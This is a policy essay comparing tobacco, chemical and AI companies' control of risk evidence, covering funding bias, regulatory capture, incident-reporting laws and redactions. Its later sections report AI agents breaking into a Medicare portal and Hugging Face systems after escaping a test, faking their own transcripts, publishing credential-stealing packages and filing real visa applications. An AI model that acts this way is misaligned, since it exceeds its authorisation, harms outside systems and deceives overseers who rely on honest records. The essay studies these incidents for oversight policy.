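A company can publish its favorable results and withhold the rest. Facebook researchers have published studies suggesting that the site helps people cope with grief and encourages them to vote, and these findings may well be true. Facebook researchers also reported that hate speech fell substantially after the company banned several important accounts at once. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no company paper reporting a failed attempt to reduce hate speech. Some attempts have probably failed, so readers can't tell whether the published success was typical.

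The design of a study can matter just as much. Researchers often report a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as strong if there were no real effect. In a 2010 study of Facebook's benefits for well-being, the company's researchers counted results with a p-value below 0.1. A later study with academics found that people who left the platform before the 2020 US election cast 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump, with a p-value of 0.015. After correcting for the number of comparisons, which raised the p-value to 0.076, the researchers judged the effect not significant, although it would still have met the 2010 standard.

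Correcting for multiple comparisons is good practice, and standards had become stricter between the studies, so this may not have been a deliberate choice. During the election research, Meta, Facebook's owner, also introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content and did not disclose them when the results appeared, which is harder to defend. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting air filters to a factory only while someone measures its pollution.

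Companies can also pay for sound research that draws attention to causes of harm other than their products. Coca-Cola funded studies of how lack of exercise contributes to obesity, much as the Council for Tobacco Research looked for other causes of smokers' diseases. A technology company can do this by studying its users rather than its product. One Facebook study argued that users' own choices contributed more to political polarisation than the site's algorithm did.

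### Counting company ties

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) is the best-known count of academics' ties to technology companies. It examined 267 tenure-track computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for links to 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The count is now mainly of historical interest because it predates ChatGPT.

Of the 149 professors with known funding sources, 77 (52%) had received a grant or award from one of these companies. On a broader measure that also counts past jobs and support during graduate study, 125 of 148 professors (84%) had a tie, as did 32 of the 33 who had published on AI ethics.

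These percentages leave out professors who did not publish enough information about their careers. The 125 professors with a known tie were 47% of the full sample, and if all the professors with missing information also had ties, the share would be 91%. The definition of a tie is also very broad, since an internship twenty years ago counts as much as a large current grant. Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that the companies meant to influence anyone, and they accept that four elite departments cannot represent all of academia.

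Counting only the company funding disclosed in acknowledgments gives a much lower number. Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, searched the acknowledgments of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that reported company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. This method misses undisclosed money and often misses help such as free computing time or model access. The database also did not include NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences.

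The company-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or charitable funding and 10 for unfunded papers. Company money may therefore have more influence on what other researchers read than its share of papers suggests. But companies may simply fund better-known researchers, or provide tools that others have to cite.

Many industry ties in social media research go undisclosed. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, checked 295 articles from leading journals for recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They found ties in 49% of the articles, but only 20% of the articles disclosed one. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the total years of company funding and collaboration.

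Industrial selection would produce this concentration, but companies may also seek out scientists who are already prominent. Company ties were also unusually common in research on why users share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work.

Readers of AI research face a similar problem. In their reference list, Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk beside any paper that an AI company published or most of whose authors work for one. This helps, but a university professor's paper gets no asterisk even if a company paid for all of the research.

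### What companies and universities study

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Strauss and colleagues classified 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability, with help from an OpenAI model.

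The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Research on bias, such as unjustified differences in how a model treats people of different races or incomes, came mostly from universities. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for risks that arise once people use a model, and found any of these risks in only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers.

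The table gives some of their counts and percentages calculated from their totals. They divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI.

| Subject | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medical settings | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
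| Persuasion, flattery, addiction and similar behaviour | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| False statements and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Copyright | 2 (0.1%) | 3 (0.1%) |

Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a focus on catastrophic risks for much of this neglect. The commercial explanation fits some of the numbers. Relative to their output, companies wrote about false statements and coding errors twice as often as universities did, and fixing those errors makes a product easier to sell. But companies and universities neglected persuasion and copyright about equally. Academics may have avoided these subjects because they could not see how customers were using the models.

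The comparison also can't show how company funding affects university research, because it sorts papers by where their authors worked, not by who funded the research. Safety and reliability made up a larger share of the companies' papers (16%) than of the universities' (12%), which is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies simply avoid the subject.

Published papers also omit the research a company withholds. Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. Strauss and colleagues cite a news report that the company was deliberately publishing less for competitive reasons, but it had also shifted many of its efforts from pure research to its Gemini models.

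Earlier disputes at Google were about what its scientists could say. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and to consult policy and public relations staff on certain subjects. Timnit Gebru, who studied AI ethics at the company, left in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the problems of large language models. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that Google fired her for refusing to retract it, but Google said she had resigned.

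### Whether funding changes the conclusions

Barnes and Bero found that authors' industry ties predicted their conclusions about passive smoking. No similar study of AI risk appears to exist. Researchers have counted industry ties, topics and citations in AI research, but these counts cannot show whether company-funded scientists find AI models safer than other scientists do.

The closest comparison comes from medicine. *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products* (Husarek, Hess and colleagues, 2024) combined 17 studies of software that looks for broken bones in X-rays. In company-funded studies, the software found 94% of fractures, compared with 89% in the other studies, but correctly cleared 86% of X-rays without a fracture, compared with 90%. The researchers did not test whether either difference could be due to chance.

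A similar study of AI risk would need enough independent research for comparison. Independent research can be scarce even for products already on sale. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found that only 50 of 131 studies of commercial AI for analyzing eye images were independent of the manufacturer.

### What company money makes possible

Much research on AI safety would not exist without company money and models. Abdalla and Abdalla write that critical work is nearly impossible unless companies grant access to their systems. They still favour sharply reducing financial ties, and want laws requiring companies to open those systems to unaffiliated academics. Bak-Coleman and colleagues reject a complete separation between academia and industry because collaboration gives academics data they could not otherwise obtain.

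Public money would not easily replace company funding. The US government spent $267 million on grants to study misinformation during the four years of the Biden administration, while Meta spent $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024. Meta spent most of that on building products, so the comparison exaggerates the difference, but even 1% of Meta's spending that year would exceed the public grants.

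Researchers with company ties also publish criticism. Gebru worked for Google when she helped write the paper that led to her departure. Two of the four researchers who wrote the 2026 study of social media research belong to a university centre that has received funding and computing credits from Microsoft, one of the companies they examined. Researchers with drug company funding helped lead the trial that exposed the dangers of the heart drugs.

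These examples show that company funding does not silence every researcher. They are weaker evidence against industrial selection, which can bias a field even when every funded scientist is free to publish. A few critical papers may have little effect if the company funds many more studies whose methods favour it.

### The Health Effects Institute

One way to reduce this problem is to let companies pay for research without choosing who does it. The Health Effects Institute, a non-profit in Boston, has funded air pollution research this way since 1980. The EPA and the motor vehicle industry have typically each provided about half of its core funding. One committee of independent scientists chooses the studies, and a separate committee reviews the results. The institute publishes the results regardless of whether they suit the industry or the EPA.

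The institute's best-known test came in the 1990s. Harvard researchers had followed adults in six American cities and found that people in places with more fine-particle pollution died earlier. The EPA used the study to support stricter air standards. Industry critics demanded the raw data, but the researchers had promised their participants confidentiality. Harvard instead let a team chosen by the institute reanalyse the data, and in 2000 the team largely confirmed the original findings.

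Carmakers gave up control over which scientists received their money, but a committee that favours applicants with long publication records may still reward scientists who became productive with companies' help. The institute that distributed the money also had an easier task than a similar institute for AI would have, because carmakers could not stop anyone from measuring the air.

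## Where the chemical, tobacco and AI cases are alike and where they differ

| Case | What the maker knew | What it hid or blocked | By what means | Who could check | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | Smoke harmed animals; nicotine kept people smoking | Its own animal and nicotine research | Closed laboratories, a laboratory abroad, lawyers, secrecy contracts | Anyone who bought cigarettes | Insiders and lawsuits |
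| Vinyl chloride | Animals developed tumours at half the legal limit | The European experiments | A secrecy agreement among companies | Any laboratory, but only employers knew which workers to study | One company reported workers' deaths |
| PFOA | The chemical reached workers' babies and neighbours' water | Blood and water tests | Not reporting them | Anyone who knew which chemical to look for | A farmer's lawyer obtained the files |
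| Patented seed | Unclear | Outsiders' experiments | A licence on the bag | Scientists with the company's permission | Scientists complained to EPA |
| OpenAI's exit agreements | Unclear | Former staff's criticism, and the agreement itself | A threat to vested equity | Former staff willing to risk their equity | A journalist obtained the papers |
| Anthropic's research speed | Its models were improving about twice as fast as before | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | Redaction | METR, by invitation | METR published its conclusion; most of that evidence is still private |

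Courts and insiders exposed the internal files of tobacco and chemical companies, but they have not done the same for AI developers. The AI cases in the table may therefore look milder because the companies hid less or because less has come out. The historical cases are also a biased sample, because historians were unlikely to write about a chemical company that reported a rat study that found harm on time. The table therefore shows what companies can do with their control of risk evidence, but not how often they do it.

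### Policy that waits for evidence

In 2024 several members of Congress and Governor Newsom opposed a California AI bill partly because nobody had yet observed the harms it was meant to prevent. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that requiring observed harm before regulating favours AI companies. AI developers produce or pay for much of the evidence about AI and decide how much of it to publish, so they may be able to withhold the evidence a government is waiting for.

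Their example is Bing Chat, an assistant Microsoft announced in February 2023, which sometimes threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report from which other developers could have learned about the technical and management decisions that led to it.

Some gaps in the evidence would exist even without secrecy. An AI model's openly prejudiced answers are easy to spot and train away, but subtler associations between groups and ideas are harder to measure and often remain. There is also no data on a disaster that has never happened. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, made nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986.

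Casper and colleagues describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that industries used in disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. Companies promoted biased science and cited the resulting doubt as a reason to wait. To show how familiar such arguments sound, Casper and colleagues present three unsigned quotations and ask readers to guess their subjects. The quotations come from a doctor discussing tobacco in 1965, members of Congress discussing AI in 2024 and an opponent of climate action in 1990.

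The quotations sound alike, but whether asking for more evidence is reasonable depends on how much already exists. By 1965 the Surgeon General had linked smoking to lung cancer. In 2024 no AI model had caused anything like the mass casualties that the California bill addressed.

The paper also fairly criticizes a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy for not disclosing the company ties of five of its seventeen authors. But five of the seventeen, including two with undisclosed ties, later worked on the report by Bommasani and colleagues, which supported public disclosure, outside testing and whistleblower protection as ways to get such evidence.

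The most useful part of the argument is its distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their models, and process regulation, which governs how they work, for instance by making them register a model or document its risks. Because process rules produce information, ignorance about risks is a reason to adopt them sooner, even when it is a good reason to postpone a ban. Companies object that such information might lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if policymakers found the information persuasive, which is how evidence-based policy should work.

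### What 100 news stories can show

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets the authorities that oversee it to serve its interests instead of the public's. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 ways that companies pursue it, from lobbying to bribery, and looked for them in 100 news stories. They drew 25 from a collection compiled by their own circle of experts. The other 75 were Reuters stories from around the time of the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act.

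Two researchers labelled each story separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 stories, some of the same for 44 and none of the same for 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any label they could not agree on, which left 249 instances.

| | Experts' collection (25 stories) | Reuters (75 stories) |
|---|---|---|
| Instances per story | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Stories that mention lobbying | 40% | 3% |
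| Stories about officials moving to or from industry | 24% | 5% |
| Stories with no sign of capture | None | 11 |

The results depend on who chose the stories. The Reuters sample is the better guide, but it also over-represents conflict, because the researchers kept only headlines that contained words such as "antitrust" or "regulation" or names such as OpenAI and Musk.

The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* reports that AI companies use techniques similar to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. Some resemblance was inevitable because the researchers used studies of those industries to draw up their list of 27 mechanisms. Most of the mechanisms concern political influence in general, and only a few, such as funding research, minimising harms and retaliating against whistleblowers, bear directly on risk evidence.

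News stories can establish that companies use a tactic, but not how common it is or whether it works, and Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure the extent of capture. News is an especially poor guide to suppressed research, because reporters can cover a lobbying campaign but not a test result that nobody has leaked. A similar sample of news stories from the early 1980s would presumably have missed Philip Morris's experiments on rats in Cologne.

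### Developers who advertise the danger

Cigarette companies denied that their product was dangerous, while some AI developers publicise the dangers of theirs. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI said that the most advanced models were dangerous and needed regulation and independent testing before release, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

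*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), an article for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, argues that warnings about extinction also steer regulation. In early 2023 politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and other harms that AI was already causing, and the EU's planned AI Act threatened AI companies' profits. According to the article, talk of extinction made those harms seem small and suggested that only the companies could control what they had built. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the industry's warning about extinction and then praised the voluntary rules that American companies had written. She later pushed to weaken the AI Act.

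This order of events suggests, but does not show, that the warnings caused the change. Kayser-Bril cites no document in which an executive describes such a plan, whereas the tobacco archives contain many. He also treats executives as duplicitous because they called for a moratorium in March 2023 but kept developing models. They may have been insincere, but a company that stops alone gives up its position without stopping its rivals.

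Experiments have tested one part of the argument. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed different accounts of AI risk to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a digital research programme in Zurich. Warnings about extinction made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these findings leave open whether such warnings affect what institutions fund and regulate, which is Kayser-Bril's main concern.

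David Krueger, one of Casper's co-authors, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the theory that AI risk concerns were a corporate publicity stunt was "demonstrably false", according to openparliament.ca. He said researchers had held these concerns for decades, long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. He is right that the companies did not invent the concerns, but they could still be using them for publicity.

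Several kinds of evidence could help separate sincere warnings from strategic ones, including whether the speaker had anything to sell at the time. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he and Sam Altman agreed in 2015 to develop AI more safely than Google and Facebook. OpenAI had no product to advertise then, although a safety mission might still have attracted staff and donors.

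A warning is also stronger evidence of real concern when the person or company making it gives something up. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 to call for a pause in development. OpenAI said that month that it had paused training of its most advanced models, which will be expensive if the pause lasts. A speech before a share sale is much weaker evidence. A commentator quoted in 凤凰网科技's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), a Chinese report on the debate, suggested that investors may value a company more highly because its models seem dangerous.

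The best evidence would be private records showing executives dismissing a danger they stressed in public. Litigation can bring out private records, as Musk's case did with the journals of OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, who had called the company's nonprofit mission "a lie", according to The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial*. Those entries concerned OpenAI's structure, not the danger of its models. Staff may also be less candid in future records, since they can write memos for a court to find, which Akselrad and Proctor call "eavescasting".

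Whatever their motive for warning about AI, companies can still control the evidence. An executive can warn that AI might kill everyone without releasing a single test result. Anthropic warned about AI that improves itself but redacted most of METR's best evidence on the subject.

### Secrecy that prevents misuse

An AI developer can sometimes claim that publishing its evidence of risk would help criminals, which R.J. Reynolds could not claim about its rat studies. That justifies hiding some details, but not everything a developer might call sensitive. For example, the number of times a safeguard failed is usually less useful to an attacker than the method that defeated it. Casper and colleagues suggest publishing redacted documents and giving the full versions to the authorities. If the authorities can keep those versions secure, the risk of misuse justifies limiting who sees the evidence,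 but not withholding it from everyone outside the company.

### When there is no proof to hide

The cigarette companies had experiments that contradicted their public statements, but an AI developer may not have such definite evidence of risk. Bommasani and colleagues argue that developers alone cannot fully understand the risks of such a new and complex technology. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit that four advocacy groups brought against five AI developers, alleges that OpenAI took days to discover that its agents had hacked an outside platform in July 2026. If so, OpenAI could not have disclosed the incident before then.

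But companies can also mislead the public about forecasts, as oil companies did. In 1968 a report for the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, predicted that carbon dioxide levels could rise 25% by 2000 and linked such increases to warming and melting ice caps. In 1980 the institute published an optimistic booklet about fossil fuels, six months after an engineer had warned its private task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Nobody could yet prove the engineer right, and the industry stressed that uncertainty in public.

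AI developers have similar evidence, including internal estimates, near misses and disagreements among their staff. But if nobody knows whether some future model would resist being shut down, there is no finding to disclose, and the remaining question is who will do the research.

### Rivals, government testers and courts

Competition did not lead cigarette companies to expose one another's failures. Philip Morris knew about the rat experiments at Reynolds and kept quiet. AI companies compete fiercely, but they may have a similar reason for restraint. A trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others too, so a company that publicised it could embarrass itself.

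Government testing is a more important difference. No government body like the UK AI Security Institute tested new cigarettes in the 1950s. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also evaluates some companies' models, but companies submit them voluntarily. Official testers can find dangers that a developer missed, but they may need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model.

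Courts may also get the evidence sooner. Smokers sued for about 40 years before litigation opened the tobacco companies' files. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT's release, and many of their claims resemble those that Meta settled in August, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). But the states could still settle before they obtain many documents.

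Meta is a useful link between the cases because it runs social networks and develops AI models. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that four of its staff gave Congress internal documents to support allegations that the company had hidden research on dangers to children. The allegations make it harder to treat technology companies as a different kind of business from tobacco and chemical companies, though they don't show that Meta hides results about its AI.

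### Slow harms and short-lived models

AI should be easier to check than vinyl chloride was in one respect, because outsiders can start testing a model on the day of its release. Cancers from vinyl chloride could take many years to appear, so outsiders had few deaths to count at first.

A finding about an AI model can go out of date within months, whereas a 1953 finding about cigarettes still mattered decades later. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 about three months after Opus 4.5. DuPont kept its pregnancy data from EPA for almost twenty years, but if an AI developer withheld a bad result for just three months, many customers could already have moved to the next model by the time it was published.

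Some harms from AI may also develop slowly in the people who use it. O'Connor (2026) notes in *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco* that it is difficult to prove that social media damages young people's mental health. To study whether chatbots harm it too, researchers would need to know who used them, how much and for what. Developers hold those records, much as chemical companies held the lists of exposed workers. In a 2024 index cited by Bommasani and colleagues, major developers averaged 47% for openness about their models' risks but only 15% for openness about the models' effects in use.

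A smoker who learned the facts could at least try to quit. Bommasani and colleagues point out that individuals cannot opt out of AI's effects on society, and DuPont's neighbours were in a similar position as long as PFOA was in their water. Evidence of such risks has to reach somebody who can act for everyone affected, because warning customers is not enough.

### The similarity that matters for policy

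The most important similarity for policy is that companies in all three industries get evidence of risk before the people who must decide what to do about their products, and can choose how much of it to show them and when. Regulators have this problem whether a company is greedy or cautious, and whether its evidence is a proof or a rough estimate.

The AI case is most like the tobacco and chemical cases when the evidence exists only inside the company, such as tests of unreleased models, records of incidents, users' conversations and staff estimates of risk. The similarity is weaker for the everyday behaviour of a released model, which outsiders can test, and weaker still for open-weight models. Tobacco is a poor guide to the dangers of models that nobody has built, because the companies may know little more about them than their critics do.

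## Which remedies for withheld evidence carry over to AI

Governments have tried to get risk evidence out of companies by making them report what they find, justify what they remove from documents, announce studies in advance, and run studies they might have preferred to skip. AI law already uses some of these methods, but often in a weaker form than chemical law does.

### Reporting dangers and incidents

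Section 8(e) of TSCA requires companies to report evidence of risk even before anybody falls ill, whereas the new AI laws mostly require them to report events, usually only after someone has been hurt.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first three are death or injury after somebody steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. In the fourth, a model deceives its developer to get around the company's controls, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

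New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the Illinois act closely mirrors the other two. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to KPMG. Unlike the earlier law, both set a deadline of 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* for New York and Carahsoft's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* for Illinois.

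| Law | What a company must report | Deadline | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chemical law, section 8(e) | Information that reasonably supports a conclusion of substantial risk | 30 days | A daily amount, with no limit on the number of days |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation |
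| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | $3 million per violation |
| European Union, AI Act | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Under all five laws, the company is the first to judge whether it has anything to report. California's penalty is small for the large developers it covers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. The maximum of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of that revenue. Until 1997, EPA could fine a chemical company up to $25,000 a day, which would have come to more than $1 million after 40 days without reporting. The EU's maximum fine rises with turnover, reaching $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion.

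The public will learn little from the California reports. The law exempts them from public records requests, and from 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services is required to publish only an anonymised annual summary. EPA, by contrast, posts substantial-risk reports online, though it stopped for three years.

### Eighty-three days to tell Australia

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the safeguards that public models usually have, and on 19 June it broke into a web portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data.

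According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on papers tabled in parliament, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September the team emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. The team said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records or other personal information. Australia's prime minister complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*).

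A reporting deadline could have shortened only part of the delay. Deadlines like California's start when a company discovers an incident, and OpenAI had recorded this one by 12 August, 54 days into the 83-day delay. If it first learned of the breach that day, a 72-hour limit would have expired on 15 August, California's 15-day limit on 27 August, and the 30-day limit that EPA sets for chemical companies on 11 September. OpenAI's email would have arrived just before the last of these.

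But the breach probably would not have triggered any of the state laws. Nobody died or was injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the published accounts do not describe the agent deceiving OpenAI. Even a report to California might not have reached Australia. SB 53 lets the state forward incident reports to its own officials and the federal government, but does not mention foreign governments or the owner of the system that a model has entered. A developer should have to tell that owner directly, because the owner is usually the one who can fix the vulnerability.

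Australian officials also lost time. Services Australia did not notice the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. A law that sets a deadline for companies to report also needs to make an office responsible for reading the reports promptly.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July, OpenAI models that had escaped from a cybersecurity test broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI.

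The officials were clearly right about the categories that require death, injury or enormous damage. The deception category is harder to rule out, because some of the agents faked their own transcripts and the test was meant to measure hacking rather than deception. The remaining question would be whether this showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk", which OpenAI has to decide first and on which it and the state could disagree in good faith.

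OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the incident, but Herbosch (2026) doubts that the law clearly required it to (*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*). The AI Act's definition of a serious incident was written for finished AI systems and covers deaths, serious injuries, disrupted infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property plausibly fits this incident, and the act seems to limit this to physical damage. The European Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines do not bind companies or courts.

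It was also unclear which models the act covers. The act mainly applies to models on the EU market, but the main model in the incident was internal and, according to OpenAI, "not intended for public release". GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and OpenAI released it while the incident was under way, which gave the EU a stronger claim to a report. Herbosch points out that OpenAI did not notify the AI Office about an incident in May, when its agents flooded a public software registry with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

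### Moving the trigger from harm to evidence

The Institute for Law & AI's *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions* would make several events reportable even if nobody is hurt, including the theft of unreleased weights, an autonomous cyberattack by a model, and a model circumventing its developer's controls. These categories would cover both of OpenAI's incidents. A company can also recognise such events more easily than it can decide whether catastrophic risk has materially increased.

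LawAI would apply the duty to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those below SB 53's computing threshold. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the main model in the Hugging Face incident exceeded that threshold. As training becomes more efficient, developers will probably build very capable models below it.

The most useful proposal for a case like the Medicare breach is a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. Without that duty, a stricter reporting rule gives developers a reason to review fewer of their logs. OpenAI recorded the breach only after 54 days, which shows how long detection can take, although the company did eventually find it by searching its own records.

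The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, argues in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that broad definitions of incidents would make serious reports hard to find among trivial ones. It wants the sharing of near misses to be voluntary, and it warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies must first work out an incident's cause.

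The objection to short deadlines has little force against California's law, because the first report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the model was in internal use. The company can add to it later. The volume of reports is a more serious concern, since EPA's own scientists struggled to find important reports among those the agency had received. Listing specific reportable events would help, but a company that runs billions of agent tasks could still have many near misses.

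The Forum also fears that companies will share less with one another if doing so triggers a duty to report. Lawmakers could prevent this by not penalising a company for what it reveals this way. GovAI wants governments to try safe harbours, which would protect companies that report early and candidly. EPA's 1991 amnesty supports the idea, because companies handed over thousands of studies once the agency had limited their fines. A safe harbour should still leave victims free to sue, so that protecting the company does not deprive them of compensation.

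Even a better incident law would miss much of what section 8(e) covers. If an in-house evaluation found that an unreleased model could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, there would be no incident to report because nothing had gone wrong yet. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases the model. Until then, the developer must send the state only summaries of its assessments of risks from internal use, normally every three months. LawAI would require fuller quarterly reports and, as AI's closest equivalent to a substantial-risk report, an update within 24 hours whenever a risk substantially exceeds the level last reported.

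California may adopt some of these changes. According to LawAI, the governor's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) directs state agencies to recommend a new definition of critical safety incidents. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), released by the governor's office on 18 November, announces further steps towards mandatory standards.

The federal government has asked AI developers for more disclosure but has required little. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website after a practice form failed to load. A White House task force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put an official in charge of designing the disclosure process. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports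 that three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents at about the same time.

A House bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would set a seven-day deadline for reporting. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), developers would report dangerous capabilities as well as incidents to the Commerce Department, which would pass the most serious incidents to Congress within 48 hours. Because it covers capabilities, the bill is closer to section 8(e) than the state laws are. But the department would set the thresholds in consultation with developers, and the bill's effect would depend on how high those thresholds were.

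Other federal proposals could remove the state duties. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the draft Great American AI Act, which would require incident reports but restrict state laws for three years. The FRONTIER Act would override the California, New York and Illinois laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the FRONTIER Act, warns that if a court struck down the act's transparency duties, its ban on state laws could remain in force. These proposals will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

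The duty to report is worth carrying over to AI, and legislatures have already accepted the principle. Existing laws would be much more effective if they covered dangerous findings and near misses, and if they required companies to look for incidents as well as report the ones they notice.

### Redactions that somebody can check

In chemical law, the best safeguard against excessive secrecy has been a regulator that reads the information companies want to keep secret. The EPA has rejected many of the secrecy claims it has reviewed since 2016. Nobody has similar authority to review and reject the redactions in an AI developer's risk report.

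Under SB 53, a developer may redact the documents that the act requires it to publish only where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, so readers should at least be able to see that something is missing. It must also keep the full text for five years.

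Suppose an AI developer removes two pages from its published safety framework and writes that they contain "security-sensitive details of model safeguards". That description would fit instructions for defeating a filter, but the developer could also stretch it to cover a chart showing that the filter failed in one test out of five. The public cannot tell which was removed, and the act does not require the developer to send the full version to anyone who could.

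The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks the act, but first needs some reason to suspect a violation. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the act "provides no systematic way to verify compliance" and that enforcement therefore depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An unjustified redaction is unlikely to be discovered in any of these ways unless an employee who has read the original complains.

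The redaction rule also has a gap, because the act requires only summaries of a developer's risk assessments, and the developer does not have to justify what it leaves out of a summary. The false-statement rule might apply if an omission made the summary misleading, but somebody would have to know about the missing result to enforce it.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out SB 53, describes the act as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while empowering government to verify what they claim. (One author has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the state office that receives incident reports.) The report accepts that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. For redactions, the act has so far relied much more on trusting companies than on verifying their claims.

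Auditors could do some of the checking. Illinois requires annual audits of whether large developers follow their own safety frameworks, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). In September California created a system for certifying independent organisations that review AI models. Either state could ask these reviewers to read the redacted passages and say publicly whether each redaction was necessary.

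A government office could also handle the number of confidentiality claims. If ten developers each published eight documents a year, it would have 80 to review, far fewer than the roughly 1,200 confidentiality cases a year that EPA has decided since 2016. The office would need a short deadline, perhaps 30 days, because a model can be out of date before a slow review ends. Claims should also expire much sooner than the ten years chemical companies get. If a training method is still valuable after two years, the developer could explain why.

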